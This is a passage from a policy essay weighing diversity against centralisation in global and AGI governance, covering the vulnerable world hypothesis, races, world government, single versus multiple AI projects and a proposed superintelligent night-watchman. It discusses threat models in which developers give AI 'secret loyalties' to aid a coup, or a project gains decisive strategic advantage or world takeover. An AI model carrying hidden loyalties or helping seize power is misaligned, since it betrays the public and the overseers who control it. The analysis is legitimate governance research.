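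He therefore considers surveillance. In his most extreme illustration, everyone wears a device with cameras and microphones, software watches the recordings, and officers intervene when it detects something suspicious. He calculates that if this cost $140 per person per year, it would take less than 1% of world GDP. States would have to build the system before they knew they needed it, because a discovery might be misused within days. If even one state refused, everyone else would be exposed.

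Bostrom claims only that it would be unreasonable to be confident that the hypothesis is false. His definition of devastation also covers less severe outcomes than the extinction in the ten-society model, such as the death of 15% of the world's population or a halving of world GDP for more than a decade. Civilisation could recover from either, so someone who accepts his hypothesis might still believe that *q*, the chance of destroying everyone, is tiny.

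Robin Hanson's reply, also called *Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2018), questions whether small groups are becoming more dangerous. He had yet to see a data series showing such a trend for guns, bombs, poisons, germs or hacking. He quotes Anders Sandberg, who found that a rifle and a nuclear weapon scored about the same on an index of lethality per dollar and saw no strong trend in the damage that small actors can do. This is evidence against the claim that the world was growing steadily more fragile, at least up to 2018, but weaker evidence against Bostrom, whose black ball could appear without any earlier trend. Hanson also complains that Bostrom looks for unfamiliar benefits of stronger government without looking equally hard for unfamiliar drawbacks.

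### Mistakes by people who mean well

A weakest-link danger can arise even when no one intends harm. *Is Instinctive Conformism an Actually Rational?* (2017) gives the example of five people who have discovered a technology that could cause grave harm and must decide whether to release it. All five want what is best for everyone. Suppose each judges independently and has a 20% chance of being wrong about whether release would do more good than harm.

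| Rule | A harmful technology gets out | A beneficial one stays secret |
|---|---|---|
| Any one of them may release it | 67% | 0.03% |
| At least three must agree | 6% | 6% |
| All five must agree | 0.03% | 67% |

If five people can each take an action that affects everyone, and each acts on personal judgement, the most optimistic of them decides for everyone. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) call this tendency for well-meaning people to act too often the *unilateralist's curse* in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. Armstrong (2016) begins *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* with the similar "winner's curse" in auctions, where the highest bidder may well be the one who most overestimated the item's value.

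The curse doesn't justify uniformity. If the five thought alike and always made the same mistake, they would be wrong 20% of the time under any of the three rules, whereas a majority of five independent thinkers is wrong only 6% of the time. A reader who commented on *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* summarised the remedy as "Think unilaterally, act multilaterally." In the table, giving everyone a veto blocks good initiatives as often as letting anyone act alone lets bad ones through.

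Sensible people can partly correct for the curse themselves. If one of the five favours release and learns that the other four have all judged it harmful, she should suspect that she is wrong. If harm and benefit seemed equally likely at the start, the four opposing judgements leave only a 1 in 65 chance that release is beneficial. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* uses a result from voting theory to show that people who reason this way may avoid the mistake, though not always, and that a majority vote would still serve them far better.

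History does not clearly show that restraint is better. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* lists people who acted against the prevailing view and did great good, including Harriet Tubman and Ignaz Semmelweis. Bostrom and colleagues concede that it is "not at all clear" that deferring to the group would have been better on balance, and suggest that the curse may have offset pressures to conform. But the list is hand-picked, and several of the dissenters on it had different aims from the authorities they defied, whereas the curse concerns people who share a goal. Most earlier mistakes were survivable, so a good record is weak evidence about technologies with which a single mistake would not be.

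### Races

Rivalry can also raise *q* by rewarding recklessness. Suppose two powers can each test a weapon, and each test has a 1% chance of destroying the world. The future is worth 100. If both powers test or neither does, they share it equally. If only one tests, it gets 90 and the other gets 10.

- If both wait, each gets 50.
- If only one tests, it can expect 0.99 × 90 ≈ 89 and the other 0.99 × 10 ≈ 10.
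- If both test, each can expect 0.98 × 50 = 49.

Each actor does better by testing, regardless of what the other does, so both test. They end up slightly worse off than if both had waited, and the rest of the world faces a 2% risk of destruction and gains nothing. A single authority would have no reason to test. AI developers may face a similar temptation.

A country racing a rival may accept a risk of catastrophe rather than lose, and the Manhattan Project came close to facing that choice. In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller worried that an atomic explosion might ignite the atmosphere, and his colleagues calculated that it would not. Bostrom asks what they would have done if they had found a 1% risk that would take ten years of study to resolve. They might well have gone ahead for fear that Germany would get the bomb first. Calculations of this kind can also be wrong. A hydrogen bomb the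 United States tested in 1954 released 15 megatons, although its designers had predicted six and thought it could produce eight at most.

The Cold War is the best evidence that rivals find it hard to escape such a race. By 1986 the nuclear states had about 70,000 warheads. Everyone knew the danger, and Bostrom estimates that eliminating most of these weapons could have saved more than ten trillion dollars, yet decades of negotiation achieved only limited disarmament. The rivals avoided nuclear war, though scholars disagree about how much of that was luck. The Cold War therefore shows that independent powers will accept a high *q*, but nobody can infer how high it was from the fact that civilisation survived.

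### Futures that nobody chooses

Competition could also spoil the future without a war or an accident. Assadi, in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, defines an *evolutionary future* as one in which competition takes the world in a direction that almost nobody would have chosen. His main historical example is the spread of farming to almost all of humanity, which nobody planned. Early farmers were worse nourished and had more disease than hunter-gatherers, but farming fed more people from the same land. Farmers could therefore outnumber and defeat their neighbours, who had to move, die or take up farming.

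This could happen again in two ways. If technology eventually stops advancing, whatever way of life is most competitive then could stay dominant for ever. Competition could also change what the competitors want. Digital minds that copy and modify themselves might gradually lose every goal that doesn't make them better workers. They might even lose consciousness, a possibility Assadi takes from Bostrom. Anyone who later ended the competition would then be choosing a future for minds that competition had already shaped.

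Assadi identifies three things that could prevent this: a world government, strong coordination between independent powers, or defence-dominance strong enough that societies can ignore their rivals. If at least one of these is necessary, the probability of an evolutionary future is at least

P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination) × P(no strong defence-dominance)

where each probability after the first assumes that the earlier safeguards are missing. Suppose the three are 70%, 60% and 50%. The product is 21%. To get it below 1% with three equal factors, someone would have to give each safeguard nearly an 80% chance of existing. Assadi recommends no particular figures. His point is that anyone who dismisses the possibility must be very confident about at least one of the safeguards.

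He also explains why recent history might make competition look weaker than it is. Many countries restrict nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels and have not yet lost out to rivals as a result, because people today are far richer than they need to be to survive and technology changes before any one set of customs can win out. If growth ends, both protections could disappear.

The argument is a problem for defenders of diversity because unrestrained competition may end in a uniform path, as in Karnofsky's galaxy. Assadi doesn't say how bad an evolutionary future would be, and he accepts that attempts to prevent one might fail or create other dangers. The claims about digital minds are speculation, but the spread of farming is real evidence that competition can override what people want. Later farming societies also produced writing, medicine and modern comforts.

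### Rivalry as a lock-in

Some supporters of world government go further and argue that the world is already locked into a bad arrangement, in which countries keep competing for power because any that stops risks conquest. A stronger international authority could guarantee everyone's safety, but the powerful states whose consent it needs are the least willing to give up their power. Countries have changed their religions, economies and moral codes while continuing to arm against one another. On this view, people who warn that a world government would cause lock-in overlook the lock-in that already exists.

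The Cold War gives this argument some support. But under the probability definition, rivalry is locked in only if a well-informed observer would give almost no chance to any other outcome, and nobody has shown that. Over thousands of years, bands have merged into cities and cities into large states, and Assadi treats world government as a real possibility, even though no state has ruled everyone. Rivalry also leaves many other choices open. States that compete for territory can still abolish slavery or extend the vote, and their citizens can compare the results.

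Independent states can unite later, but the subjects of a world government with AI police might never be able to separate again. Staying divided is therefore valuable because it keeps both options open, provided that civilisation survives long enough to choose. Bostrom replies that states may not have time to unite, since negotiating a treaty can take decades and a dangerous discovery could spread within days.

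### The risks of a world authority

The combined model treats a world government only as a way to reduce danger. A world government would also bring its own chance of permanent tyranny, *t*. If such a tyranny is as bad as extinction, the uniform world's risk becomes 2% + *q* + *t*. When *q* is 0.5%, the world government is no longer safer than ten diverse societies once *t* exceeds about 3% per century.

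In an essay for the Cato Institute, Ilya Somin argues that a democratic world government would run a substantial risk of becoming a dictatorship. He supposes that the chance is 1% each year and writes that this adds up to 37% over a century. The correct figure is 63%, because 37% is the chance that the government stays democratic. If ten separate democracies ran the same risk independently and none recovered, the chance that all ten fell within a century would be about 1%. However, past waves of dictatorship suggest that such failures are far from independent.

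Most dictatorships end, so *t* is much smaller than 63%. Somin guesses that the chance of global totalitarianism within a century or two of forming a world government is "far less than 50 percent", which could be above or below the 3% threshold. The historical evidence concerns national governments. *Singleton*, an essay on the risks and benefits of a single world government, notes that there has never been a large, isolated, modern democracy to learn from. It concludes from an informal reading of history that dictatorships are not very stable, but past dictatorships have always had neighbours, and none has had AGI.

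Surveillance that would stop a lone terrorist would also stop a dissident, so a government that lowers *q* in this way probably raises *t*. Bostrom acknowledges this and leaves open whether a world government would do more good than harm.

A world government might not remove the dangers that justify it. A commenter on *Singleton* objects that wars between states could become wars between factions of one state. Somin adds that fear of retaliation has helped to prevent nuclear attacks since 1945, and that a tyrannical world government with the only nuclear weapons could bomb a rebellious city without that fear. Hanson, in *Beware Competent World Govt*, worries that a competent world government whose goal was to preserve itself and please its residents might block every rival while its population lived comfortably but shrank to nothing.

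### Making each actor less dangerous

People could instead lower *q* and keep their independent societies. In the combined model, reducing it from 0.5% to 0.15% would cut the risk for ten diverse societies from 5.4% to 2.0%, slightly below the uniform world's. Bostrom recommends *differential technological development*, which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones, such as systems that detect outbreaks early. He also suggests having a few closely monitored companies make DNA to order, so that individuals don't need their own synthesis machines.

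Missile submarines made rivals safer without uniting them. Before the mid-1960s, American war plans leaned much more towards striking first in a crisis. Once both sides had submarines that an enemy couldn't find, neither could expect to escape retaliation, so a first strike made less sense. Many nuclear strategists credit such forces with stabilising the Cold War, though we can't know what would have happened without them.

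Protection probably won't always be available. There may never be a good defence against a nuclear explosion, and Assadi thinks it is unclear whether mature technology will favour defence or attack. Protective inventions also have to be widely deployed to work, while a weapon may need to succeed only once. Lowering *q* is worthwhile in any world, but nobody can guarantee that it will stay below one in 600.

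### Agreeing on a few matters

Societies might also agree to control the worst dangers while remaining different in everything else. Assadi describes how fishers in Alanya, Turkey, stopped overfishing in the 1970s without outside enforcement. They limited licences, divided the water into numbered spots, drew lots for them and moved along one spot each day. States similarly cut the pollution that was destroying the ozone layer under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, without a world government forcing them to.

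Somin concludes that a few major powers could handle most global problems together, since each is big enough to know that the arrangement will fail without it. This works well for greenhouse gases, because the harm depends on total emissions and a handful of economies produce most of them, but it works badly for weakest-link dangers, where one country's lapse is enough to cause harm. Even if five great powers control their laboratories perfectly, a virus can still escape from a laboratory in a sixth country.

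Disarmament agreements are also hard to verify. For a 2015 programming contest, entrants had to write software that appeared to check whether an object was a real nuclear warhead but secretly cheated. The winning program looked sound to expert readers and would have accepted an object with very little nuclear material as a warhead. A state could have used it to get credit for dismantling warheads it had kept.

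The successes are therefore good evidence that independent actors can cooperate, but mostly when cheating was visible and one cheat couldn't ruin everything. The failure to disarm after 1945 is equally good evidence that cooperation can fail when cheating might bring a decisive advantage. Bostrom says his argument supports central power only for the highest stakes, such as preventing wars between great powers and stopping acts that nearly everyone condemns. An authority limited to those tasks could leave each society's constitution, religion and economy alone, but it would still need access to every dangerous laboratory and enough force to deal with a country that refused its inspectors.

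## One AI project or several

An authority that inspected only laboratories making viruses or bombs could leave the rest of society alone. AI laboratories are harder to separate from the rest of society, because their products may one day run the courts, the army and the power stations. The number of groups that build AGI could therefore affect how many ways of life survive its arrival.

*Centralised AI governance* means any arrangement that puts the development or control of the most capable AI under one authority. People use this and similar phrases for four proposals that would affect diversity in different ways.

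| Proposal | What changes | What becomes less diverse |
|---|---|---|
| National merger | A government merges its country's AI developers, or closes all but one | Designs, safety methods and the people who control AI |
| Joint project | Several governments build AGI together and stop anyone in their countries from building it separately | Designs and safety methods, though several governments share control |
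| Common rules | Separate developers follow the same safety standards | Whatever the standards prescribe |
| Pace limits | Separate developers may not advance faster than an agreed rate | Very little, if the limits bind everyone |

A national merger removes the most diversity, but some technical variety has already been lost. Models from different companies often make the same mistakes, so merging five companies would destroy less than five companies' worth of technical variety, though it would still replace five independent owners with one.

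The effect of common rules depends on how regulators write them. If a rule requires only that a system not help anyone make a bioweapon, developers can meet it in different ways. If it prescribes one test, every approved system could share a flaw that the test misses.

### Races

Davidson and Hadshar, who study how AI could concentrate power, ask what would happen if all Western AGI projects merged or all but the leading one closed. By "Western" they mostly mean American. They don't count a regulator that approves large training runs as centralisation if separate developers still do the training. A commenter on their post objected that rules strict enough to stop a race would amount to centralisation anyway, since one body would decide who could train what. Davidson answered that this body still wouldn't have sole control of the technology.

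A single Western project would have no Western competitor, so its managers would have less reason to neglect safety. Davidson and Hadshar think the gain might be modest, because teams inside the project could still race one another and regulation could restrain separate companies. Competition can also make AI safer, because rivals look for faults in each other's systems, publish safety research to appear responsible and try to attract customers who want reliable products. One commenter had seen no such "race to the top" in the previous year and doubted that companies would give valuable safety discoveries to their competitors.

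Merging US AI projects into one could lengthen or shorten the country's lead over China. A long lead lets a country pause at the most dangerous stage, between human-level AI and *superintelligence* (AI far more capable than any human). If the United States is twelve months ahead and gains six more by pooling its companies' chips, its lead grows to eighteen months. But if China responds by merging its own developers and gains ten months, the lead shrinks to eight.

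A merged American project could also be slower than separate projects, because it would probably be more bureaucratic and less inventive. China might try to delay it, for example by blockading Taiwan, where most advanced chips are made. And if American leaders had justified the merger as a way to beat China, they would find it politically hard to pause, even with a long lead.

### Concentration of power

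Davidson and Hadshar are more confident that a single project would concentrate power. It would have more resources than any of the separate projects, and fewer outsiders would have both the expertise and the incentive to expose its misconduct. It would have less reason to sell its best systems widely and cheaply, so everyone else would have less access to advanced AI. It would also probably work more closely with the American government, because a president couldn't be as involved in each of five projects as in one.

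A government could design the project to limit these effects. It could let many companies adapt the project's models and compete to sell them, and it could legally bar the project from funding politicians or buying newspapers. But a monopoly shares its technology only for as long as the policy lasts, whereas a company with competitors has to keep selling good products to survive. Davidson and Hadshar ask what would stop the project from ignoring its checks and balances once it became extremely powerful, and they haven't seen a convincing answer.

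They worry most about a coup. A small group might use the most advanced systems to seize the government, and if technological growth were explosive enough, it could then make its rule permanent or take over the world. The group might prepare by giving the AI *secret loyalties*, hidden biases towards the interests of its developers or a few conspirators. With several projects, rival experts might discover these loyalties, and no group would have sole access to the best systems. But competition could also make the loyalties harder to detect, if executives used the need for speed as an excuse to skip the checks that would reveal them.

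### Information security

Anyone who steals a model's *weights*, the numbers that encode what it has learned, can run a copy of it. If terrorists or a reckless government could do great harm with a copy, one theft from any project would be enough to create that danger. If thieves have an independent 10% chance of succeeding against each of five projects, the chance that at least one project loses its weights is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. A single project would be safer if thieves had less than a 41% chance of succeeding against it.

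A single project would have fewer systems to defend and more money to defend them with. But it would be a much more tempting target, and attacks might begin before its defences were ready. Governments could also provide or require strong security at several companies. Davidson and Hadshar think centralisation is more likely to stop weaker thieves than China, which has great resources and would have even more reason to attack.

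### Probably bad, but very uncertain

Their best guess is that centralisation is "probably net bad", because the danger from concentrated power outweighs the uncertain benefits. They are more certain that nobody should be confident it would be good. They also think the difference between good and bad versions of either arrangement matters more than the number of projects. A single project could be an accountable public body or an unchecked monopoly, and separate projects could have excellent regulation or regulation that wastes time without preventing disasters.

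They list several ways in which they could be wrong:

- It may be possible to secure one project against theft but not several.
- Regulation may fail to restrain competition between Western companies.
- China may lack the chips to speed up, so a merger really would lengthen the American lead.
- Somebody may find a reliable way to stop a single project from abusing its power.
- AI takeover or the spread of terrible weapons may be a much bigger danger than concentrated power. Davidson and Hadshar put the risk of catastrophe from misaligned AI below 10%, which is lower than many others do, and they haven't modelled the comparison.
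- Politicians may be able to achieve a good version of a single project but only bad versions of several.

Centralisation may also be inevitable, in which case it would be better to design it well than to oppose it. One argument that it is inevitable is that training will become too expensive for more than one project. Davidson and Hadshar reply that high costs lead to few projects, not necessarily to one. If building AGI cost $100 billion and the market for it were worth $250 billion, two projects could split the revenue and both make a profit.

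Another argument is that the leading project will gain a *decisive strategic advantage*, Bostrom's term for a lead large enough to allow complete world domination. Regulators could make this less likely by requiring the leader to sell competitors the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective computing power of its best model. The leader would still be extremely powerful, but others could follow more closely. This rule would use centralised regulation to keep several developers in the race.

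### Diversity or protection against a coup

Having several AI projects can be useful because they have different methods and values or because they have different owners. Either benefit can exist without the other. Five companies with different owners could have identical methods and values, while a single owner could run five teams whose methods and values differ.

| Possible benefit of several projects | Five identical companies | One owner, five different teams |
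|---|---|---|
| Somebody tries a safety method that the others overlooked | No | Yes |
| People explore many kinds of future | No | Only if the owner allows it |
| Rivals have a reason to expose secret loyalties | Yes | No |
| Nobody has sole access to the best systems | Yes | No |
| Dissatisfied customers can go elsewhere | Yes | No |

The benefits in the first two rows come from diversity, and those in the last three come from independent ownership. Davidson and Hadshar base their conclusion on both. They fear that centralisation would make humanity less likely to reflect collectively and explore different futures, but their detailed arguments mostly concern coups and unchecked power. Someone who saw no value in diversity could still accept their conclusion. Even if coups could be perfectly prevented, premises 3 and 4 would remain reasons to keep several projects, though weaker ones if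 the merger is easy to reverse.

### One bad apple or one good one

The commenter thought Davidson and Hadshar had left out an important argument for having fewer projects, which applies Bostrom's urn to AI. Each project draws from an urn of possible AIs, some of them misaligned, so more projects make drawing a misaligned one more likely, even if nobody is racing. The commenter also thought attackers would have the advantage over defenders, because humans die easily and give in to threats, so one misaligned system could do more harm than several aligned ones could prevent.

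Davidson replied that one responsible laboratory might be enough to make the others safe. It could discover how to align AI and share the method, prove by experiment that standard training produces dangerous systems, or show that a company can be both careful and profitable. He would rather have five projects of which two had solved alignment than one project with a two-in-five chance of solving it.

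His example can be taken further by giving each of the five projects an independent 40% chance of success.

| What civilisation needs | One project | Five projects |
|---|---|---|
| At least one project succeeds | 40% | 92% |
| Every project succeeds | 40% | 1% |

Five projects are far better than one if only one has to succeed, but far worse if a single failure is fatal. If the projects share blind spots, both figures for five projects move towards 40%, so the number of projects matters less.

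Davidson thinks that one success will matter more than one failure over the next few years, but that this could reverse once AI can design weapons that could destroy the world. The commenter was more pessimistic about companies sharing what they learned, but agreed that a shareable solution to alignment would probably make a real difference. If Davidson is right about the reversal, it would make sense to have several projects now and much tighter control later. It would be hard to know when to switch, and companies would have to give up their independence just when it had become most valuable.

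### How a project could become a government

Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) describes how the first AGI project could become a world government without anyone intending it. If people know how to align AI, the project has to decide whose instructions its systems will follow. The most obvious choice is its own governing board, which would then have the final say over those systems and any they built.

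Suppose AGI then improves itself so quickly that it soon becomes superintelligence. The project might automate nearly the whole economy, disarm other countries without bloodshed, stop anyone else from building superintelligence and claim the resources of space. The world would then have a singleton because one project had finished first, and that project's board would decide whether to hand power back, perhaps by releasing the weights.

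This requires AI progress to be very fast, stay fast for a long time, and happen mostly within the project. If progress stalls after a few months, competitors can catch up. If the project depends on foreign factories for its chips, their governments can demand a share of control. Forethought says the evidence doesn't rule out these conditions, but doesn't claim to know how likely they are.

The outcome also depends on who runs the project. A private company is the least likely to become a world government, because its own government has an army and can monitor the company and seize it. A national government doesn't face that constraint, but other countries could threaten war or withhold chipmaking equipment. A coalition of governments might control the entire chip supply and would leave fewer powerful countries outside to resist it.

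Forethought nevertheless concludes that the possibility makes a coalition more desirable. Company boards weren't designed to govern countries, and a company's AGI might obey its chief executive or a few large shareholders. Governments have more experience with political power and a better claim to it. They would probably take over a successful company anyway, and a hurried takeover might leave no time to involve other countries. If several governments share control and one becomes authoritarian, the others can resist.

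Forethought prefers a project run by a coalition of democracies to one run by every country, partly because it doubts that the United States would accept the latter. It also cites a survey of 24 countries in which 64% of respondents approved of government by the military or a strong leader, compared with 31% in the countries most likely to join the project. Countries left out would get large benefits and credible promises that the project would respect their sovereignty, so they would have less reason to attack it.

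Its argument about moral diversity is less convincing. Going from one ruler to a hundred million citizens increases the number of people represented a hundred-million-fold, while going from hundreds of millions to all eight billion increases it only about tenfold. But in Forethought's own models, citizens who vote every few years count as powerholders only if they have a real share of control. If the leaders of nine governments made all the decisions, there might be only nine powerholders, and the differences between them would matter a great deal.

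Forethought holds these views weakly. It argues only that the possibility of an accidental world government is a reason to favour a democratic coalition, and it leaves open whether other considerations outweigh that reason. A coalition reduces the risk that one country's leader becomes a dictator, but Forethought also considers it the kind of project most likely to end up ruling the world.

### The case for one international project

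MacAskill makes the fullest case for such a coalition in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026). He proposes an "Intelsat for AGI", named after the international organisation that built the first global communications satellite network. The founding members would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, and countries essential to making advanced chips, such as the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. They would ban frontier training for AI research outside the project and hire one or more companies to do the work. The arrangement would be temporary, and American votes alone would not be enough to pass major decisions.

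The main attraction of a single project is that it would have more time. Without close competitors, it could pause for several months during an intelligence explosion to test its systems, and it could develop helpful abilities before dangerous ones. MacAskill wants it to begin with training runs perhaps three to ten times larger than otherwise, to get well ahead. This would bring AGI sooner, but he would accept that in exchange for more control over when to stop and start.

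He also gives the United States reasons to join. Other members would guarantee supplies of chips and share the cost, which he expects to reach a trillion dollars for the largest training run by the end of the decade. They could also refuse to supply essential equipment if the United States went ahead alone. Governments might make such threats, far-fetched as they may sound now, if they believed that a rival was about to become all-powerful.

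One project could be a single point of failure, especially if the United States seized it. MacAskill proposes spreading the data centres across the founding countries, with half in the United States, and giving the leaders of every founding country access to kill switches. If technically possible, the project would also encrypt the model weights and divide them among the founders, so that no country could run the model alone.

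These measures could make a seizure much harder, but they do little about a hidden flaw in the AI. Data centres in ten countries would still run the same model, and all the founders would depend on it. MacAskill relies on the extra time for testing to deal with technical flaws, but that helps only if the testers know what to look for. Hiring several companies to build separate systems would protect better against a shared mistake, as long as the project didn't make them use the same design.

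MacAskill's case for an international project is strongest when the alternative is a project run by the United States alone. Forethought expects the international version to reduce catastrophic risk significantly compared with a US-only one. MacAskill lists concentrated power and reduced innovation as drawbacks of an international project compared with well-regulated private companies. He favours the international project only tentatively, so his view is closer to Davidson and Hadshar's than it first appears. They compare one Western project with several, while much of his argument is about who should control the project if there is only one.

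Intelsat's history also shows how a monopoly can end. According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance*, the organisation faced competition from domestic satellite systems in the 1970s, regional systems in the 1980s and fibre-optic cables in the 1990s, and it passed into private ownership in 2001. Intelsat's members could use these alternatives, but an AGI project that enforced a ban on outside training could prevent alternatives from appearing.

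*Open global investment as a governance model for AGI* describes a way to share the benefits without a single public project. One or more companies, owned by investors around the world, would build AGI under government rules. This could be quicker to arrange and would give many countries a stake in success. But spreading a company's shares across many countries doesn't add technical variety, and dividends don't give shareholders control over the company's AI.

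### What governments and companies did in late 2026

Neither kind of single project made much progress. In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, Ackerman (2026) called for public ownership, which could lead to a national merger but wouldn't require one. Trump said the American government "might" take stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic, according to CoinGape's *Donald Trump Says US Government Might Take Stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic*. The precedent was its roughly 10% stake in the chipmaker Intel, which came without a board seat. Similar stakes would give competing developers a common shareholder but leave them separate.

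Mother Jones' *Trump calls on AI to speed up science* (2026) reports that companies also committed over $2.4 billion to the Genesis Mission. This federal programme brings together government laboratories, universities and industry for scientific research, so it pools resources without merging the developers.

A joint international project looked even less likely. At a summit in Shenzhen in November, Trump said he opposed "any form of globalist regulation", while the Canadian prime minister, Mark Carney, called the lack of global governance an "enormous risk", according to Daily Sabah's *Trump says US against 'globalist regulation' of AI in any form*. MacAskill's plan depends on American consent, so Trump's opposition is a serious obstacle for now.

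Common rules made more progress, though mostly as voluntary promises. On 29 September Trump and six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes a one-page agreement under which companies monitor their models, set up internal teams to check the controls, hire external auditors and report to independent board committees. On 4 October Trump announced a federal Super Intelligence Force, due to report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days.

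Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord includes no common auditor or single testing method. Companies can therefore check their systems in different ways, but they sometimes depend on the same tester. The test incidents that Meta and Google disclosed in 2026 both involved the same outside firm. The signatories also agreed to develop standards together, which could spread good practice or a common mistake.

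At a meeting on 3 December, the companies agreed to hire their auditors by the end of the year and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The deadlines make these promises easier to check but don't give them the force of law.

The dialogue between the United States and China is also mainly about common rules, which two rivals can follow while still building very different systems. Trump and Xi agreed in September to set up a channel for warning each other about serious AI incidents. HeadTopics' *Scott Bessent Previews US-China AI Dialogue Ahead of Shenzhen Talks* (2026) reports that before the leaders' November meeting, Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said the two sides also expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models and keeping humans in charge. Afterwards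 he said the leaders had agreed that AI shouldn't take major military actions autonomously. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) also cites the account from China's state news agency, in which Xi spoke more generally about keeping AI under human control.

The heads of the laboratories went further and asked for limits on the pace of development. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that on 12 September the four biggest laboratories endorsed slower development. A lawsuit soon accused Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google of making an illegal agreement (AP, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, 2026). Competition law generally allows companies to share technical information about threats, but Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* explains that existing guidance doesn't settle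 whether they may coordinate the pace of development or the timing of releases.

On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked Congress to consider a package of laws, which Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026) describes. It combines common rules, such as compulsory audits, with a pace limit that would make developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next. OpenAI's leaders proposed limits on how much more intelligent than humans AI may become. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind backed the British prime minister's call for a global pact based on human control, which would be a common rule.

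Anthropic also delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, although UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that smaller-scale research continued. The company made this decision about its own model rather than as part of an agreed limit. Eleven weeks after Amodei's first appeal in September, Congress had passed no new law on the subject.

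David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", because large companies can absorb the fixed costs of compliance and small ones can't. Amodei's company would benefit, but that doesn't make the proposed safeguards useless. A $50 million audit would be a minor expense for a company earning $50 billion a year but unaffordable for one earning $20 million. Common rules could therefore reduce the number of developers without any mergers, unless smaller or less dangerous models were exempt.

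A limit on the pace of AI development could keep more developers near the front. Suppose one company is two months ahead of another, and AI does so much of the research that each new model takes only a month to build. The leader is two generations ahead. If every company must wait another three months before using a new model to build the next, a generation takes four months, and the same two-month lead is only half a generation. The leader would then be less likely to gain a decisive strategic advantage.

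The delay works only if everyone waits. If Chinese developers could continue without it, they would build four generations in the time an American company built one. Bessent listed testing, human control and warnings about incidents as topics for the US–China dialogue, but he did not list a common pace.

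## Central rules that leave alternatives open

A delay that binds every AI developer and a ban on engineered plagues both need someone to enforce them. But an authority strong enough to enforce either could also stop a country from trying a different economy or religion. Three tests help show whether the authority's design limits the worst dangers without making everything else uniform.

1. Does it contain the dangers that any single actor could trigger?
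2. Does it avoid common-cause failure, in which one flaw in the authority harms every society?
3. Can people undo it if it proves to be a mistake?

A world government with one constitution and AI police might pass the first test but would fail the second and probably the third. Today's independent states do better on the second and third, but they fail the first if a single laboratory can release something that kills everyone.

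### A short list of binding rules

The simplest compromise is a short list of rules that bind everyone, while each society decides everything else for itself. In *The precipice*, Ord guesses that the safest course is only the few binding constraints needed to stop people in one or two countries from endangering humanity. The list might ban weapons that could kill everyone, the conquest of one society by another, and laws that stop people from emigrating. On the earlier figures, one authority over ten diverse societies has the lowest total risk of any arrangement, provided the authority neither makes the societies alike nor becomes a tyranny.

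Short lists tend to grow, however. Somin points out in a Cato Institute essay that central governments in the United States, Canada and Australia have all taken power from their states or provinces, often during crises. If a virus escaped from a laboratory, for example, a world body with the right to inspect laboratories might demand control over all medical research. Politicians also tend to defend local power only when it suits their party. Somin thinks federal limits have had some success, but he is only moderately optimistic that they would restrain a world government.

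### A superintelligent night watchman

Neyman (2025), in *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future*, proposes giving the job to a superintelligent AI. The name comes from the *night-watchman state*, which the philosopher Robert Nozick popularised and which does little more than protect people from violence and theft. Neyman's watchman would protect countries in a similar way. If Russia prepared to invade Poland, the watchman would warn Russia that the invasion would fail. If Russia went ahead, the watchman would destroy Russia's weapons without injuring anyone.

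The watchman would also prevent large-scale bioterrorism and stop anyone from building a rival superintelligence that might interfere with its work. National police would still handle ordinary murders. The watchman would keep improving itself so that other people's AI could safely become more capable too. Neyman imagines it as the centrepiece of a treaty between the United States and China. The two countries would agree on its duties and check that nobody had given it secret loyalties. The plan assumes that people have already learned to align AI.

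If that assumption holds, the watchman should pass the first test. It does badly on the second, because every country would depend on one system. Neyman suggests two watchmen instead, a Chinese one overseeing the United States and its allies and an American one overseeing everyone else. But if each had its own territory, a lapse by either could let a virus escape and spread everywhere.

Several watchmen could instead guard the whole world together. Suppose each has a 1% chance per century of missing a lethal danger and a 1% chance of using force when it shouldn't, and that their failures are independent.

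| | A danger gets through | Force is used wrongly |
|---|---|---|
| One watchman | 1% | 1% |
| Two, and either may act alone | 0.01% | 2% |
| Two, and both must agree | 2% | 0.01% |
| Three, and two must agree | 0.03% | 0.03% |

Three watchmen are about thirty times safer than one on both counts, but only if they fail independently. If their common-cause fraction were 0.56, the correlation that Hossain and colleagues found among leading AI judges, each risk would be almost 0.6%, more than half of what it is with one watchman.

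The third test depends on how people could amend the watchman's duties or retire it. Neyman would require a consensus of the major powers, which would stop a temporary majority from turning the watchman against the majority's enemies but would also block many improvements. If each of ten powers independently had a 90% chance of accepting a good amendment, all ten would accept it only 35% of the time. Neyman adds that the rules shouldn't name today's powers, since a treaty that named the United States and China might still favour them when hardly anyone lived there.

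A commenter objects that the watchman would do much more than keep the peace. It would also prevent early claims to space, permanent AI-enforced dictatorships and underhand negotiating tactics such as extortion. These duties require political judgement, because most negotiators use some pressure. Even the ban on invasion is hard to define. Another commenter asks what the watchman should do if China sent police to arrest people in Taiwan, or if a government began killing a minority that then tried to secede. The watchman might protect a tyrant's borders for ever if it ignored such questions, but settling them all would mean making policy for the whole world.

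Surveillance creates a similar problem. One commenter suggests using AI inspectors that report only on banned weapons and then have their memories erased, which would be impossible with human inspectors. Another replies that people would have little reason to trust a government's promise to search for nothing else, and that a government with the power to search everywhere would be tempted to use it for other purposes. Transparent software might help, but the people being searched would need to be able to check it themselves.

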